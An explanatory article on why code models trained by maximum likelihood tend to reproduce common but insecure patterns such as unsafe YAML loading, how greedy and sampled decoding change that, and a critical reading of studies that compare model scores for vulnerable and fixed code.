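# Why code models trained on likelihood favour common but insecure code, and how decoding changes that

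## How a code model scores code and how a decoder picks from the scores

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs, usually continuing from a description in English or from the first lines of a file. Companies train these models on very large amounts of human-written code, and programmers use them through assistants such as GitHub Copilot. Some of that code contains security weaknesses, and Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* that the models have learned these vulnerable patterns too.

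A code model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, given the text so far. A separate procedure, the decoder, uses those probabilities to produce a program. Most users encounter the decoder only as a setting called "temperature", if at all, but the same model with the same prompt can produce a safe program under one decoder and an exploitable one under another.

### Tokens, scores and training

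A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In code, a token might be a function name, part of one, a bracket or a run of spaces. The choice of vocabulary affects how many tokens a piece of code takes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe building Codex, the OpenAI model behind the early Copilot, on the vocabulary of GPT-3, a model for general text. Indentation used up many tokens, so they added tokens for runs of whitespace, which let them represent the same code with about 30% fewer tokens.

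A causal code model writes from left to right, one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on everything before it. The probability of a whole program x, made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, is the product of these conditional probabilities. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so people take logarithms and add:

log P(x) = Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, the sum of log-probabilities is measured in nats. A token with probability 1 adds 0 to the sum, one with probability 0.5 adds −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds −4.6. When a user supplies a prompt, the sum includes only the tokens the model writes after it, and their probabilities are conditional on the prompt.

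No log-probability in the sum can be positive, so long programs tend to score lower than short ones, regardless of quality. Chen and colleagues generated many candidate programs per problem and used the model's scores to pick one. Picking the program with the highest average log-probability per token beat picking at random, but picking the one with the highest sum could do slightly worse than random.

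Training uses the same quantity with the sign reversed. The cross-entropy of a text of N tokens is

cross-entropy = −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

and training adjusts the model's parameters to make this number as small as possible on the training text. That amounts to giving the training text the highest possible probability, hence the name maximum-likelihood training. (The exponential of the cross-entropy is the perplexity, which is lower for text that looks more usual to the model.) For Codex the training text was 159 GB of Python from public GitHub repositories, and Chen and colleagues tracked progress by computing the cross-entropy on code they had held back. Nothing in the formula refers to what a program does when it runs. A file with a security hole counts exactly as much as a file without one, and the loss falls as the model's probabilities come to match how often each continuation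 occurs.

### One call, two ways to write it

An example will make this less abstract. YAML is a plain-text format that programs use for configuration files and for exchanging data, and PyYAML is a Python library that reads it. Suppose a program has received a YAML file from a stranger and holds its contents in a variable called `blob`. Here are two ways to load it:

```python
config = yaml.load(blob, Loader=yaml.Loader)   # can run code hidden in the file
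config = yaml.safe_load(blob)                  # cannot
```

Both lines return the same result for an ordinary file of names, numbers and lists, but they differ when the file is hostile. The maintainers of PyYAML give a one-line demonstration in which loading a string makes the computer execute a shell command. `yaml.Loader` is the library's original, exploitable loader, which the maintainers keep under that name for backward compatibility and otherwise call `UnsafeLoader`. The second line builds only simple objects such as integers and lists and prohibits functions and classes, according to *unsafe-yaml-load (S506)*, a documentation page for Astral's Python checker Ruff. The example names its loader explicitly because the behaviour of the bare call `yaml.load(blob)` depends on the library's version. The call was exploitable before version 5.1, which added a warning and switched to a more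 restricted loader.

The secure and insecure versions first differ right after `yaml.`, and this position is called the decision point. Suppose that the model there gives `load` a probability of 0.70, gives `safe` (the first half of `safe_load`) 0.25, and spreads the remaining 0.05 over everything else. These probabilities, like all the others in this example, are illustrative and don't come from a real model. Suppose also that after `safe`, the model gives `_load` 0.98, the opening bracket 0.99, `blob` 0.95 and the closing bracket 0.97. The log-probability of `safe_load(blob)` is then −1.50 nats, of which −1.39 comes from `safe`, because the model is unlikely to start the secure call but very likely to complete it once started.

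The decision point depends on which two programs you compare, though, and a model can still produce secure code after `load`. For example, `yaml.load(blob, Loader=yaml.SafeLoader)` is secure but starts the same way as the insecure line. The decision point for that pair comes after `Loader=yaml.`, so the 0.70 on `load` is not quite the probability of an insecure program.

### What a decoder does with the scores

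A trained model defines a probability distribution over all the programs that could follow a prompt, rather than mapping the prompt to a single program. Fu and colleagues say that earlier work on secure code generation treated the step from distribution to program as a black box.

A decoder cannot, in general, find the most probable program, because it would have to compare every possible sequence, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10 to the power 470 sequences of 100 tokens. The substitute that takes the least computation is greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. In the example it writes `load` every time. Greedy decoding should always give the same output for the same prompt, and it nearly always does. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, generated three greedy completions in each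 of 324 cases and found only two cases where the completions got different test results, which they attributed to rounding in the graphics processor.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable program, because the most probable next token may lead only to improbable continuations. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping a fixed number B of partial programs (the beams). At each step it extends all of them by one token and keeps the B most probable results, and at the end it returns the most probable finished program. Like greedy decoding, it is deterministic. Beam sampling, which Fu and colleagues introduce for code, also keeps B partial programs but draws them at random according to the model's probabilities, so repeated runs can produce different programs.

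The other family of decoders works by drawing each token at random. Pure sampling uses the model's probabilities as they stand, and would write `safe` at the decision point about one time in four. Temperature reshapes the distribution before the draw. The model computes a raw score uᵢ, called a logit, for each token i in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

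p(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

At T = 1, temperature leaves the model's distribution unchanged. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely token, and a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, but as T approaches 0, the most likely token's probability approaches 1. By convention, "temperature 0" therefore means greedy decoding, as it does in *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

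Truncation removes improbable tokens before the draw and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens (k = 1 is greedy decoding). Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set shrinks to a token or two where the probability is concentrated and can grow to about a thousand where it is spread out. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed top-p sampling to remove the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together are drawn often enough to derail a text. Chen and colleagues adopted top-p sampling for Codex with p = 0.95. People often reshape the distribution with temperature and then truncate it.

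The most probable output can differ from the best one, even when security is not a concern. Holtzman and colleagues found that beam search with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model for prose, tended to get stuck repeating the same phrase, and that the text it produced was far more probable, token by token, than human writing. They expected less trouble in tasks such as translation, where the input closely constrains the output. Code probably falls between prose and translation, since a prompt fixes what a function should do but leaves open how to write it.

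### Naming and finding weaknesses

The standard vocabulary for describing what makes a program insecure is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community-developed list that MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains. Each CWE number stands for a type of weakness, while a particular flaw in a particular product gets a CVE identifier (OpenSSF, *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, 2025). Version 5.0, which MITRE released on October 28, 2026, contains 956 weaknesses (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026). The dangerous YAML call is a case of CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data, which means turning stored data back into live objects without making sure that the result is valid.

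Studies of generated code have to judge thousands of programs, so many use static analysers, which look for weaknesses without running the code. These tools typically model how data moves through a program and search for paths from a "source", where outside input enters, to a "sink", where it could do damage. MITRE's *CWE-502* entry rates this method as highly effective for the YAML kind of weakness, but states only that it finds some instances.

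Analysers differ in what they report. Bandit, a widely used Python analyser, classifies unsafe uses of `yaml.load` as CWE-20, improper input validation, under its rule *B506*, whereas Datadog's rule *avoid deserializing untrusted YAML* classifies them as CWE-502. This difference matters only when counting by CWE number. Missing an unsafe call is a worse problem. The simple scanner in Jiang and colleagues' experiments checks for seven dangerous patterns, including `yaml.load()` without a `Loader`. On that description, it would miss `yaml.load(blob, Loader=yaml.Loader)`, which specifies a loader, but an unsafe one. Any count of insecure programs therefore depends partly on which cases the tool's rules cover.

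### Dangerous code and missing code

The YAML weakness comes from a call in the program, and replacing that call removes it. Other weaknesses come from something missing, such as a check that the programmer never wrote. One of these, missing authorization (the program never checks whether a user is allowed to do something), rose from ninth place to fourth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). Deserialization of untrusted data ranked fifteenth.

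The CWE number alone does not show which kind a case is. For each of the 91 prompts in their benchmark, Fu and colleagues specified what a secure answer must contain. Three of the prompts they list concern path traversal (CWE-22), where an attacker escapes from the folder the program meant to confine them to. The secure answer calls a safe library function for two of these and adds a check on the path for the third. Across the benchmark, a secure answer needs a safe library for 42 prompts, input validation for 19 and an array bounds check for 6.

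The distinction matters because omitted code has no token of its own, so there is no single point at which to read its probability, as there is in the YAML case. For example, a function that unpacks an archive should verify each file's path first. The verification could begin on the first line or the sixth, as a loop or as a helper function with any name, so the probability of a secure program is spread over many different texts. The model omits the check by writing some other reasonable line at each opportunity. If it gave a 5% chance to starting the check at each of ten lines, sampling would still omit it in about 60% of programs (0.95 to the tenth power), though no single step would look like a mistake. Greedy decoding would omit it every time if something else was more probable at each of those lines.

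A half-written program is also hard to judge. Fu and colleagues observe that if the code has not yet cleaned up the user's input, it may still do so later, so nobody can tell whether the finished program will be safe. The YAML call, by contrast, is recognizably unsafe as soon as the model has written it.

Sternfeld and colleagues have some evidence that the difference is also visible inside models. They made tiny random changes to the prompts of a benchmark that tests both function and security, and ran them through three open code models. In one case they changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the description of an archive-unpacking task, and DeepSeek-Coder dropped the path check it had written for the original prompt. They then trained small classifiers on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it had written any code, to predict whether the code would both work and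 be secure. The mean AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.753 for nine weakness types where the usual fix adds a guard or transforms the input. It was 0.674 for nine where the usual fix changes one local choice, such as an algorithm or a parameter.

The researchers think a guard changes the shape of the whole function, so whether the model writes one is settled early, while a local choice can depend on the next-token distribution at a single position. The YAML call looks like a local choice. The explanation is plausible, and it fits exceptions such as broken AES encryption, which takes several statements to fix and scored highest among the local choices. But the gap between guards and local choices is modest, and the researchers sorted the eighteen types by hand. They suggest testing the explanation by training classifiers on the model's internal state while it is writing, to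 see whether local choices then become easier to predict.

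## Why likelihood training favours the common implementation

The probability of 0.70 for `load` in the YAML example was invented. In a real model, this probability comes from the training data, as a short derivation shows.

### From counts to probabilities

Take a context that occurs many times in the training text, say a few lines that open a settings file and end in `config = yaml.`. Let q(v) be the share of those occurrences in which the next token is v, and let p(v) be the probability that the model gives to v. The average loss at this position is

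L = −Σᵥ q(v) log p(v)

which is the same as

L = −Σᵥ q(v) log q(v) + Σᵥ q(v) log (q(v) / p(v))

The left-hand sum depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The right-hand sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when p matches q for every token. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data.

Suppose that 70% of the occurrences continue with `load` and 30% with `safe`. Four possible models would then have these losses:

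| Probability of `load` | Probability of `safe` | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.64 |

The model that strongly prefers the secure call has the highest loss of the four. The numbers in the table would be the same if `load` were the secure call and `safe` the dangerous one.

The derivation assumes that the same context occurs many times, but almost no stretch of code longer than a few lines does. A real model has to estimate frequencies from similar contexts, and it learns to treat contexts as similar when that helps prediction. If programmers who write "untrusted input" in a comment use `safe_load` more often, a model that uses the comment will have a lower loss. The relevant frequency is therefore always conditional on the prompt.

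### How greedy decoding turns 70% into 100%

Sampling at temperature 1 from the ideal model would reproduce the 70/30 split. Greedy decoding would write `load` every time, even if the split were 51/49. The decoder causes this exaggeration, since training penalises a model that puts 0.99 probability on `load`. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, also argue that deterministic generation amplifies the biases of the training data, while sampling can produce rarer secure patterns.

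Greedy decoding also amplifies secure majorities. If 70% of programmers wrote `safe_load`, greedy decoding would remove the insecure 30% entirely. An average over many tasks can therefore hide the effect. For example, if nine kinds of task have an insecure share of 2% and a tenth has 70%, sampling gives insecure code 8.8% of the time and greedy decoding 10%. These averages are close, but under greedy decoding all the failures fall on the tenth kind of task, where every user gets the insecure version.

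Greedy decoding can pick the insecure version even when only a minority of programmers use it. Suppose that 40% of programmers use a dangerous call, 35% use a safe call from one library and 25% use a safe call from another. The safe calls total 60%, but greedy decoding compares single tokens, so it picks the dangerous call.

### The premise, and what is in the training data

The argument assumes that, among the training contexts the model treats as similar to the prompt, the most frequent continuation at the decision point is insecure. This can be true even if most code is secure, which it is by the available counts. Lee and colleagues ran three static analysers over 150,000 Python files from GitHub and found vulnerabilities in 26,147, about 17%. *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) used Bandit alone and found problems in 6,965 of 113,811 Python functions, about 6%. *Quality In,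 Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) used Semgrep and found security issues in roughly 1% of 4.4 million functions. The rates probably differ partly because a file has more room for a flaw than a function, and partly because the studies used different tools.

None of these percentages measures how often code is insecure where there is a choice between a secure and an insecure implementation. Deserialization of untrusted data, the weakness in the YAML example, was the most common security problem that Improta and colleagues found. It appears in about 10,500 functions, which is about a quarter of the affected functions and 0.24% of the dataset. But most functions never deserialize anything. If only 15,000 of the 4.4 million did, 70% of those would be insecure, even though 99.8% of all functions would be free of the flaw. The 15,000 is hypothetical, and the argument depends on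 the real number.

At some decision points, most existing code is plausibly insecure. C programs often reserve memory with `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`. If n is large enough, the multiplication overflows and the program reserves too little memory. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) found this unguarded line in the output of all seven models they tested. They attribute it to the training data, because C code on the internet "overwhelmingly lacks overflow guards". This claim matches how people write C, but it is an impression, and they give no count to support it.

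Fixes don't necessarily reach the training data either. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) examined the cleaner subset of The Stack v2, a public training collection, and found 19,944 file versions for which a newer version fixes a known vulnerability. The search would have missed any fix that doesn't mention a CVE identifier.

### Early signs in Codex and Copilot

The 2021 Codex paper contains a version of this argument. Chen and colleagues expected the model to continue insecure code with more insecure code, even if it was capable of better, because it was trained to match the data. In an appendix, they asked Codex models of several sizes to set up encryption, using five prompts and about 30,000 samples. They counted a result as clearly insecure if it used an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits or the AES cipher in ECB mode, which leaves patterns in the data visible. The models often chose such settings,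 and larger models were not reliably better over a tenfold range of size. This would be expected if larger models mainly estimate the same frequencies more accurately. But the appendix does not report how common short keys and ECB mode were in the training data, so it cannot show that frequency was the cause.

Another of their experiments put three solved problems in front of each new task, with either correct solutions or subtly buggy ones. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code regardless helped only a little. These results fit a model that has learned that buggy code tends to appear alongside other buggy code. Lack of skill cannot easily explain the growing gap, since the larger models were more skilled.

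Two later studies tested whether models reproduce known mistakes more often than the known corrections. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023) used one-statement bugs from Java projects, mostly unrelated to security, and found that Codex and similar models wrote the bug perhaps twice as often as the fix. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022) gave Copilot 153 situations in which a programmer had introduced a vulnerability. Copilot wrote the same vulnerability in 51 cases, the fix in 39 and something else in 63.

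The Copilot study concludes that Copilot is less likely than a human to introduce these vulnerabilities, but it included only cases where a human had introduced one. Copilot reproduced the bug in 51 of the 153 cases and the fix in 39. If the two were equally likely, those 90 cases would split at least this unevenly about one time in four. OpenAI also kept Codex's training data private, so outsiders could not check whether the bug or the fix was more common in it.

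### Changing the training data

A better test is to train the same model twice, with and without the flawed code. Xia and Alalfi did this with CodeT5, training one copy on all 113,811 functions and another on the 106,846 that Bandit did not flag, both for five epochs. They then gave each copy five short descriptions of risky tasks, such as running a shell command or checking whether a user exists in a database.

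Only the database task showed a security difference between the two copies. The copy trained on everything pasted the username into the SQL query, which lets an attacker inject commands, while the copy trained on clean code used placeholders. Both copies used the safe JSON format for deserialization. On the other three tasks, both produced code too broken to judge, in one case repeating two lines 54 times. Xia and Alalfi submitted each prompt three times and got identical output, so the security difference comes from a single pair of programs. They rightly call their evidence weak. CodeT5 also differs from the causal code models that most assistants use, because it is an encoder-decoder model, which reads the whole description with a separate network before writing.

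Improta and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a causal model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 4.4 million Python functions, and a second copy on the same set after removing 219,723 functions with quality issues and 37,253 with syntax errors. Each copy wrote 551,641 functions from the same descriptions. The share of these functions with at least one quality issue fell from 5.85% to 2.16%, and the two copies did about equally well on a standard test of working code (51% and 50%).

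Most of those issues concern maintainability and good practice. Security findings alone fell 45%, from about 5,030 to 2,760. That is still a large effect from changing only the data, and it is the best causal evidence for the argument, but it has two weaknesses. First, Semgrep both cleaned the data and graded the output, so the experiment provides little evidence about flaws that Semgrep cannot detect. Second, some findings are not really vulnerabilities. In the paper's example, the copy trained on cleaned data replaces the broken hash function MD5 with SHA-256 in a function that hashes vehicle listing numbers, where an attack may not matter.

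The 2,760 remaining findings appeared even though the second fine-tuning set contained no function that Semgrep had flagged. Some probably come from DeepSeek-Coder's original training on two trillion tokens, which fine-tuning did not erase. Others may be the model's own mistakes. Improta and colleagues saw such mistakes outside security. The copy trained on the full set often left the parentheses off a method call or wrote an `if` with two identical branches. Both errors were rare in the human code, so frequency cannot fully explain flawed output.

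Experiments this controlled are rare. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on training data and generated code. Ten link vulnerable training examples to insecure output, but few of the 114 change one property of the data while holding everything else constant.

### Other explanations

Leaving security out of a prompt may lead models to write insecure code, but it does not always do so. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Iha et al. (2026) say that generated code defaults to the insecure option unless the developer states the security requirement. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) asked several assistants for a function that returns an image by name, without mentioning security. Google's Gemini wrote code that opened whatever path the user supplied, while IBM's watsonx used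 a library function that confines access to one folder.

Asking for security doesn't always help, either. Blain and Noiseux repeated 50 prompts on five models with an added instruction to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, and for memory allocation it hardly changed. Their detector, which their own company makes, counts an unguarded `malloc` as vulnerable even if the rest of the program would keep the requested size small, so the absolute rates may be too high, but this is a weaker objection to the small change. If the main cause were that prompts don't mention security, the instruction should have prevented most of the vulnerabilities. If the main cause is instead how common insecure code is in the training data, the instruction is just more context, and it helps only as far as that data links such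 wording to guarded code.

A different explanation is that models can recognise insecure code but fail to apply that knowledge when they write code. Blain and Noiseux showed models 89 of their own vulnerable programs, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. This result is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 89. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more convincing example from a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The task was to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. The model noted that `#` and `?` would make a prefix invalid, but then wrote a check that covered only slashes and empty input. An attacker could enter `evil.com#` and redirect the request.

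There are also traces of this knowledge inside the model. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) shows that in Llama 3.1 8B, the internal activations on the tokens of a secure password hash point in the opposite direction to those on an insecure one.

The frequency argument is compatible with a model having knowledge it doesn't use. A model that can tell careful files from careless ones predicts both better, so training rewards it for learning the difference, but nothing in the loss rewards it for preferring the careful version. The Han case is harder to explain this way, because the warning was already in the context and the model still left out the check. Training data in which code ignores a danger that was just stated can't be very common. It seems more likely that the model failed to carry the point from its reasoning into the code.

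Old code and tutorials explain why an insecure version is common, so they support the premise more than they offer an alternative to it. The bare `yaml.load(blob)` was the normal call for years before PyYAML 5.1. He and colleagues describe a study that counted deprecated calls in public repositories and then looked for them in model completions. Tutorials plausibly add short examples that leave out error handling and checks. However, neither Xia and Alalfi nor Improta and colleagues separated tutorial code from production code, so their experiments cannot show how much tutorials contribute.

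### When models do better than the human answers

*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (Rashidi, 2026) compared 411 programs from nine open-weight models with 117 human answers from Stack Overflow on 31 tasks. Each program's score is the share of the listed secure patterns it contains minus the share of the listed insecure ones. The models averaged 0.40 and the human answers 0.12. If models simply reproduced human habits, the two averages should be about the same.

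The gap between the model programs and the human answers is partly an artefact. Regular expressions detect the secure patterns, and longer programs have more chances to match them. The model programs average 50 lines, compared with 14 for the human answers. Many of the human answers are also old. Still, some differences are too large for length to explain. Every model program for storing passwords used a strong hashing method, compared with 17% of the human answers.

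This rules out the simplest frequency account, in which a model is as insecure as a typical human answer. The conditional version is still possible, because Stack Overflow is only one part of the training data, and newer repositories and documentation may well favour strong password hashing. If they do, a decoder that favours the most probable token would raise a secure majority towards 100% of the output. But Rashidi did not count the training data, and the conditional version explains very little if it can fit any result by assuming a suitable majority. Testing it would require counting continuations at particular decision points in a public training set and comparing them with the model's output at those points.

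The models did worse than the humans on some tasks. They passed user input to a shell in 42% of programs for the relevant task, against 14% of the human answers, and half of their programs for setting up session cookies or similar logins contained a hardcoded secret key. Yet when the task was to load a secret, all twelve model programs read it from the environment or a secret store. This difference is what one would expect if the prompt's context determines which coding habit a model reproduces. Rashidi's explanation is that a model asked for a complete program fills in every value, including the key. That is also plausible, and the instructions did ask for a complete solution.

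### What later training changes

The derivation describes pre-training, but current assistants go through further training. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example requests and good responses. The objective is usually still maximum likelihood, so the same derivation applies with a different dataset, and the ideal model now matches the frequencies in the chosen responses. If those responses use `safe_load`, the model will learn to prefer it. If developers choose responses only because the code works, insecure patterns from pre-training can persist unchanged.

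Reinforcement learning replaces the objective. The model writes complete answers, a person or a program assigns each one a reward r, and training raises the average reward. Developers often add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. For an insecure program a and a secure program b, the best solution then satisfies

P(a) / P(b) = P₀(a) / P₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

where P₀ is the starting model's probability. If the reward only checks whether the program passes its functional tests, and both programs pass, the exponential equals 1 and a 70/30 ratio stays 70/30. For the secure program to overtake, its reward would have to be higher by more than β × ln(70/30), about 0.85β.

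Without the penalty, the majority can even grow. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.42 to the insecure program, 0.18 to the secure one and 0.40 to programs that fail the tests, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. In the simplest form of gradient training, each program's logit rises at a rate of P × (r − average reward), where P is the program's probability and r is its reward. The average reward is 0.6, so the insecure program's logit rises at 0.168 and the secure program's at 0.072. Both programs get the same reward, but the gap between them widens because the model writes the insecure one more often. Real training is more complicated because programs share tokens and parameters.

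How far the argument applies to current assistants therefore depends on what their developers reward. Morkonda and colleagues say that popular tools use human ratings of security in training, which would counter the bias toward common but insecure code wherever the raters notice the flaw. Iha et al. point out that safety training against harmful content does not carry over to writing secure code. All six reasoning models that Han and colleagues tested, including releases from 2026, still wrote working programs that failed security tests. Because all six had been through later training, this result cannot show how much of the problem is left over from pre-training. Comparing a base model with its finished version on the same prompts would show this.

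Reasoning models choose an implementation earlier, when they draft code in their reasoning. Han and colleagues found that between 52% and nearly 100% of the lines in the final code had already appeared, word for word, in such a draft. The model is largely copying when it writes its answer, so an insecure line in the draft becomes highly probable in the answer, regardless of how often it appeared in the training data. A decoding setting meant to change the choice has to act while the model is writing the draft.

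## Comparing the probability of a secure and an insecure version

If the insecure way of writing something is more common, a model trained on likelihood should give it the higher probability. Anyone who can run an open-weight model can test this without generating any code, by having the model score a piece of code with a known weakness and its corrected version. Melo, Reis and colleagues did this for more than 2,000 real vulnerabilities in *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?*. The result depends heavily on the choice of score. One score favours the insecure version in about 84% of their pairs, and another favours the secure version in about 75%.

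### How to score a pair

Security fixes in public repositories supply the pairs, with the code before each fix as the insecure version and the code after it as the secure one. The model processes one version from left to right and computes next-token probabilities at each position. The test software records these probabilities and notes the one for the token that actually comes next, without sampling a token. It then does the same for the other version.

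Melo and colleagues combine these probabilities into three scores. One is the summed log-probability, log P(x). For a version x with N tokens, the other two are:

perplexity(x) = exp(−log P(x) / N)

entropy(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ [−Σᵥ P(v | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) log P(v | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)]

The summed log-probability measures how probable the exact text is. Perplexity uses the average per token, so a long text doesn't automatically score worse than a short one. Either can be computed from the other if the number of tokens, N, is known, because log P(x) = −N × log perplexity(x).

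Entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions are, regardless of which token comes next. At the decision point in the YAML example, the model gave `load` a probability of 0.70, `safe` 0.25 and everything else 0.05. If that 0.05 all belonged to one token, the entropy there would be 0.75 nats. Both versions have the same entropy at this point because the text before it is the same. Entropy therefore can't be used to tell which call the model favours there, and it can differ between the versions only at later tokens.

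To express a pair as a single number, Melo and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry loss, which comes from a 1952 method for ranking things by paired comparisons:

L = log(1 + exp(−β (log P(secure) − log P(insecure))))

With the default β = 1, the loss is the negative logarithm of the secure text's share of the two texts' combined probability. Two equally probable texts give a loss of 0.69. The loss is almost exactly 50 when the insecure text's log-probability is 50 nats higher, and almost exactly 0 when the secure text's is 50 nats higher. The mean loss over many pairs is therefore roughly the average amount by which the insecure version's log-probability exceeds the secure version's, counting pairs where the secure version is more probable as zero.

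### Results for six base models

Melo and colleagues started from 11,205 security commits and kept those that fixed a vulnerability with a single commit to a single file. They also required at least 30 examples of each weakness type. This left 2,516 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, covering 2,422 vulnerabilities and 25 CWE types. They used six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters to score the changed lines together with some surrounding code. All six are base models, which have only been through pre-training. This makes them useful for studying the effect of frequency, but the results are weak evidence about assistants whose developers later trained them on human ratings or tests.

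The table shows how often each score favoured the fix, and how many more tokens the fix had on average.

| Model | Extra tokens in the fix | Summed log-probability | Perplexity | Entropy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 71 | 15.5% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 8.2% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 71 | 16.1% | 74.4% | 76.2% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 75 | 15.0% | 75.9% | 75.6% | 8.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 79 | 16.0% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 8.9% |
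| CodeLlama-13B | 79 | 16.3% | 75.2% | 75.3% | 9.2% |
| Mellum-4B | 136 | 15.3% | 72.5% | 72.4% | 7.5% |

The paper's headline is that models are biased toward insecure code in about 92% of cases. That number is the complement of the last column. It counts a pair as misaligned if any one of the three scores favours the flaw, even if the other two favour the fix. A model with no leaning at all would do badly under this rule. If each score were an independent coin toss, all three would favour the fix one time in eight, and the model would count as misaligned in 87.5% of pairs. (The real scores are correlated, so the true baseline is probably lower.)

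All three scores favour the flaw in only 13.7% of pairs, so at least one favours the fix in about 86%. Applied in reverse, the rule would therefore count the models as biased toward secure code in about 86% of pairs. In the largest group, about 60% of pairs, the fix has better perplexity and entropy but a lower summed log-probability. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the 92% is largely due to the summed score, and they defend the rule by arguing that this score determines what the model writes.

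Among the twelve weakness types with detailed results, missing null-pointer checks (CWE-476) have the lowest mean loss for every model, at 30 to 39 nats, and out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787) have the highest, at 71 to 88. SQL injection has a mean loss of 66 to 78, well above the 45 to 55 for out-of-bounds reads, which doesn't fit the paper's description of memory errors as the worst area and injection flaws as a better one. SQL injection is also among the five worst types for CodeLlama-13B. On those SQL pairs, the fix has a perplexity about 2 points lower on average, but it has the better summed score only 14% of the time.

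The models do worst on division by zero (CWE-369) under the stricter test, which requires all three scores to favour the fix. CodeLlama passes on none of these pairs, and StarCoder2 and DeepSeek-Coder pass on about 2.8%. The models do best on uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400), with a pass rate of around 20%. However, some types have only about 30 pairs, so a single pair can noticeably change the rate. One pair out of 36, for example, is 2.8%.

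### Longer fixes get lower totals

*SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) notes that secure programs are typically longer because they contain extra checks and error handling. Each extra token lowers a program's total log-probability, by 0.7 nats on average at a perplexity of 2 and by 1.6 at a perplexity of 5. A fix that adds 75 tokens would therefore lower the total by about 50 to 120 nats through length alone.

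Averaged over the twelve detailed weakness types, the observed loss ranges from 50 nats (CodeLlama-13B) to 62 nats (Mellum-4B). The extra length of the fixes could account for all of it. Mellum, which has the highest loss, also has the vocabulary that splits the fixes into the most extra tokens.

A more direct argument doesn't rely on averages. In about 60% of all pairs, the fix has both lower perplexity and a lower summed log-probability. Since the sum equals −N × log perplexity, this can happen only if the fix has more tokens. If both versions had the same number of tokens and their perplexities stayed the same, the fix would have the higher summed log-probability in all of these pairs. These pairs make up more than 70% of those in which the summed score favours the insecure version.

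Melo and colleagues tested whether length explains the result by correlating the number of extra tokens with whether the summed score favoured the fix. For CodeLlama-7B, the correlation was −0.078, and the effect was not significant in a logistic regression (p = 0.595). They concluded that length does not explain the result.

This control tests whether a fix with more extra tokens is less likely to win than a fix with fewer. But a yes-or-no count treats a loss of 20 nats the same as a larger one. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, 16 fixes are 5 tokens shorter than the flawed code and win, 82 are 20 tokens longer and lose, and two are rewrites that are 2,800 tokens longer and also lose. Length decides every pair, and the average fix is 72 tokens longer, but the correlation between extra tokens and winning is only −0.09 because the two rewrites dominate the calculation. The usual significance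 test for logistic regression also fails here, because it gives a large p-value when the predictor separates the outcomes perfectly.

The real pairs won't be this tidy, but the published statistics seem inconsistent. A correlation of −0.078 across roughly 2,500 pairs would be highly significant, yet the paper reports p = 0.595 for the same predictor and outcome. A better control would use only pairs in which both versions have about the same number of tokens, but the paper does not report this.

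### Perplexity has its own bias

If perplexity is the fair score, the models favour secure code 75% of the time. Melo and colleagues interpret their perplexity result the opposite way. They report a large effect size for the perplexity difference (0.83) and say it indicates a substantially higher probability for insecure code. But this kind of effect size measures how consistent a difference is, and the direction has to come from the data. The perplexity differences mostly favour the fix, so the large effect size means that the fix is quite consistently more predictable per token for the models.

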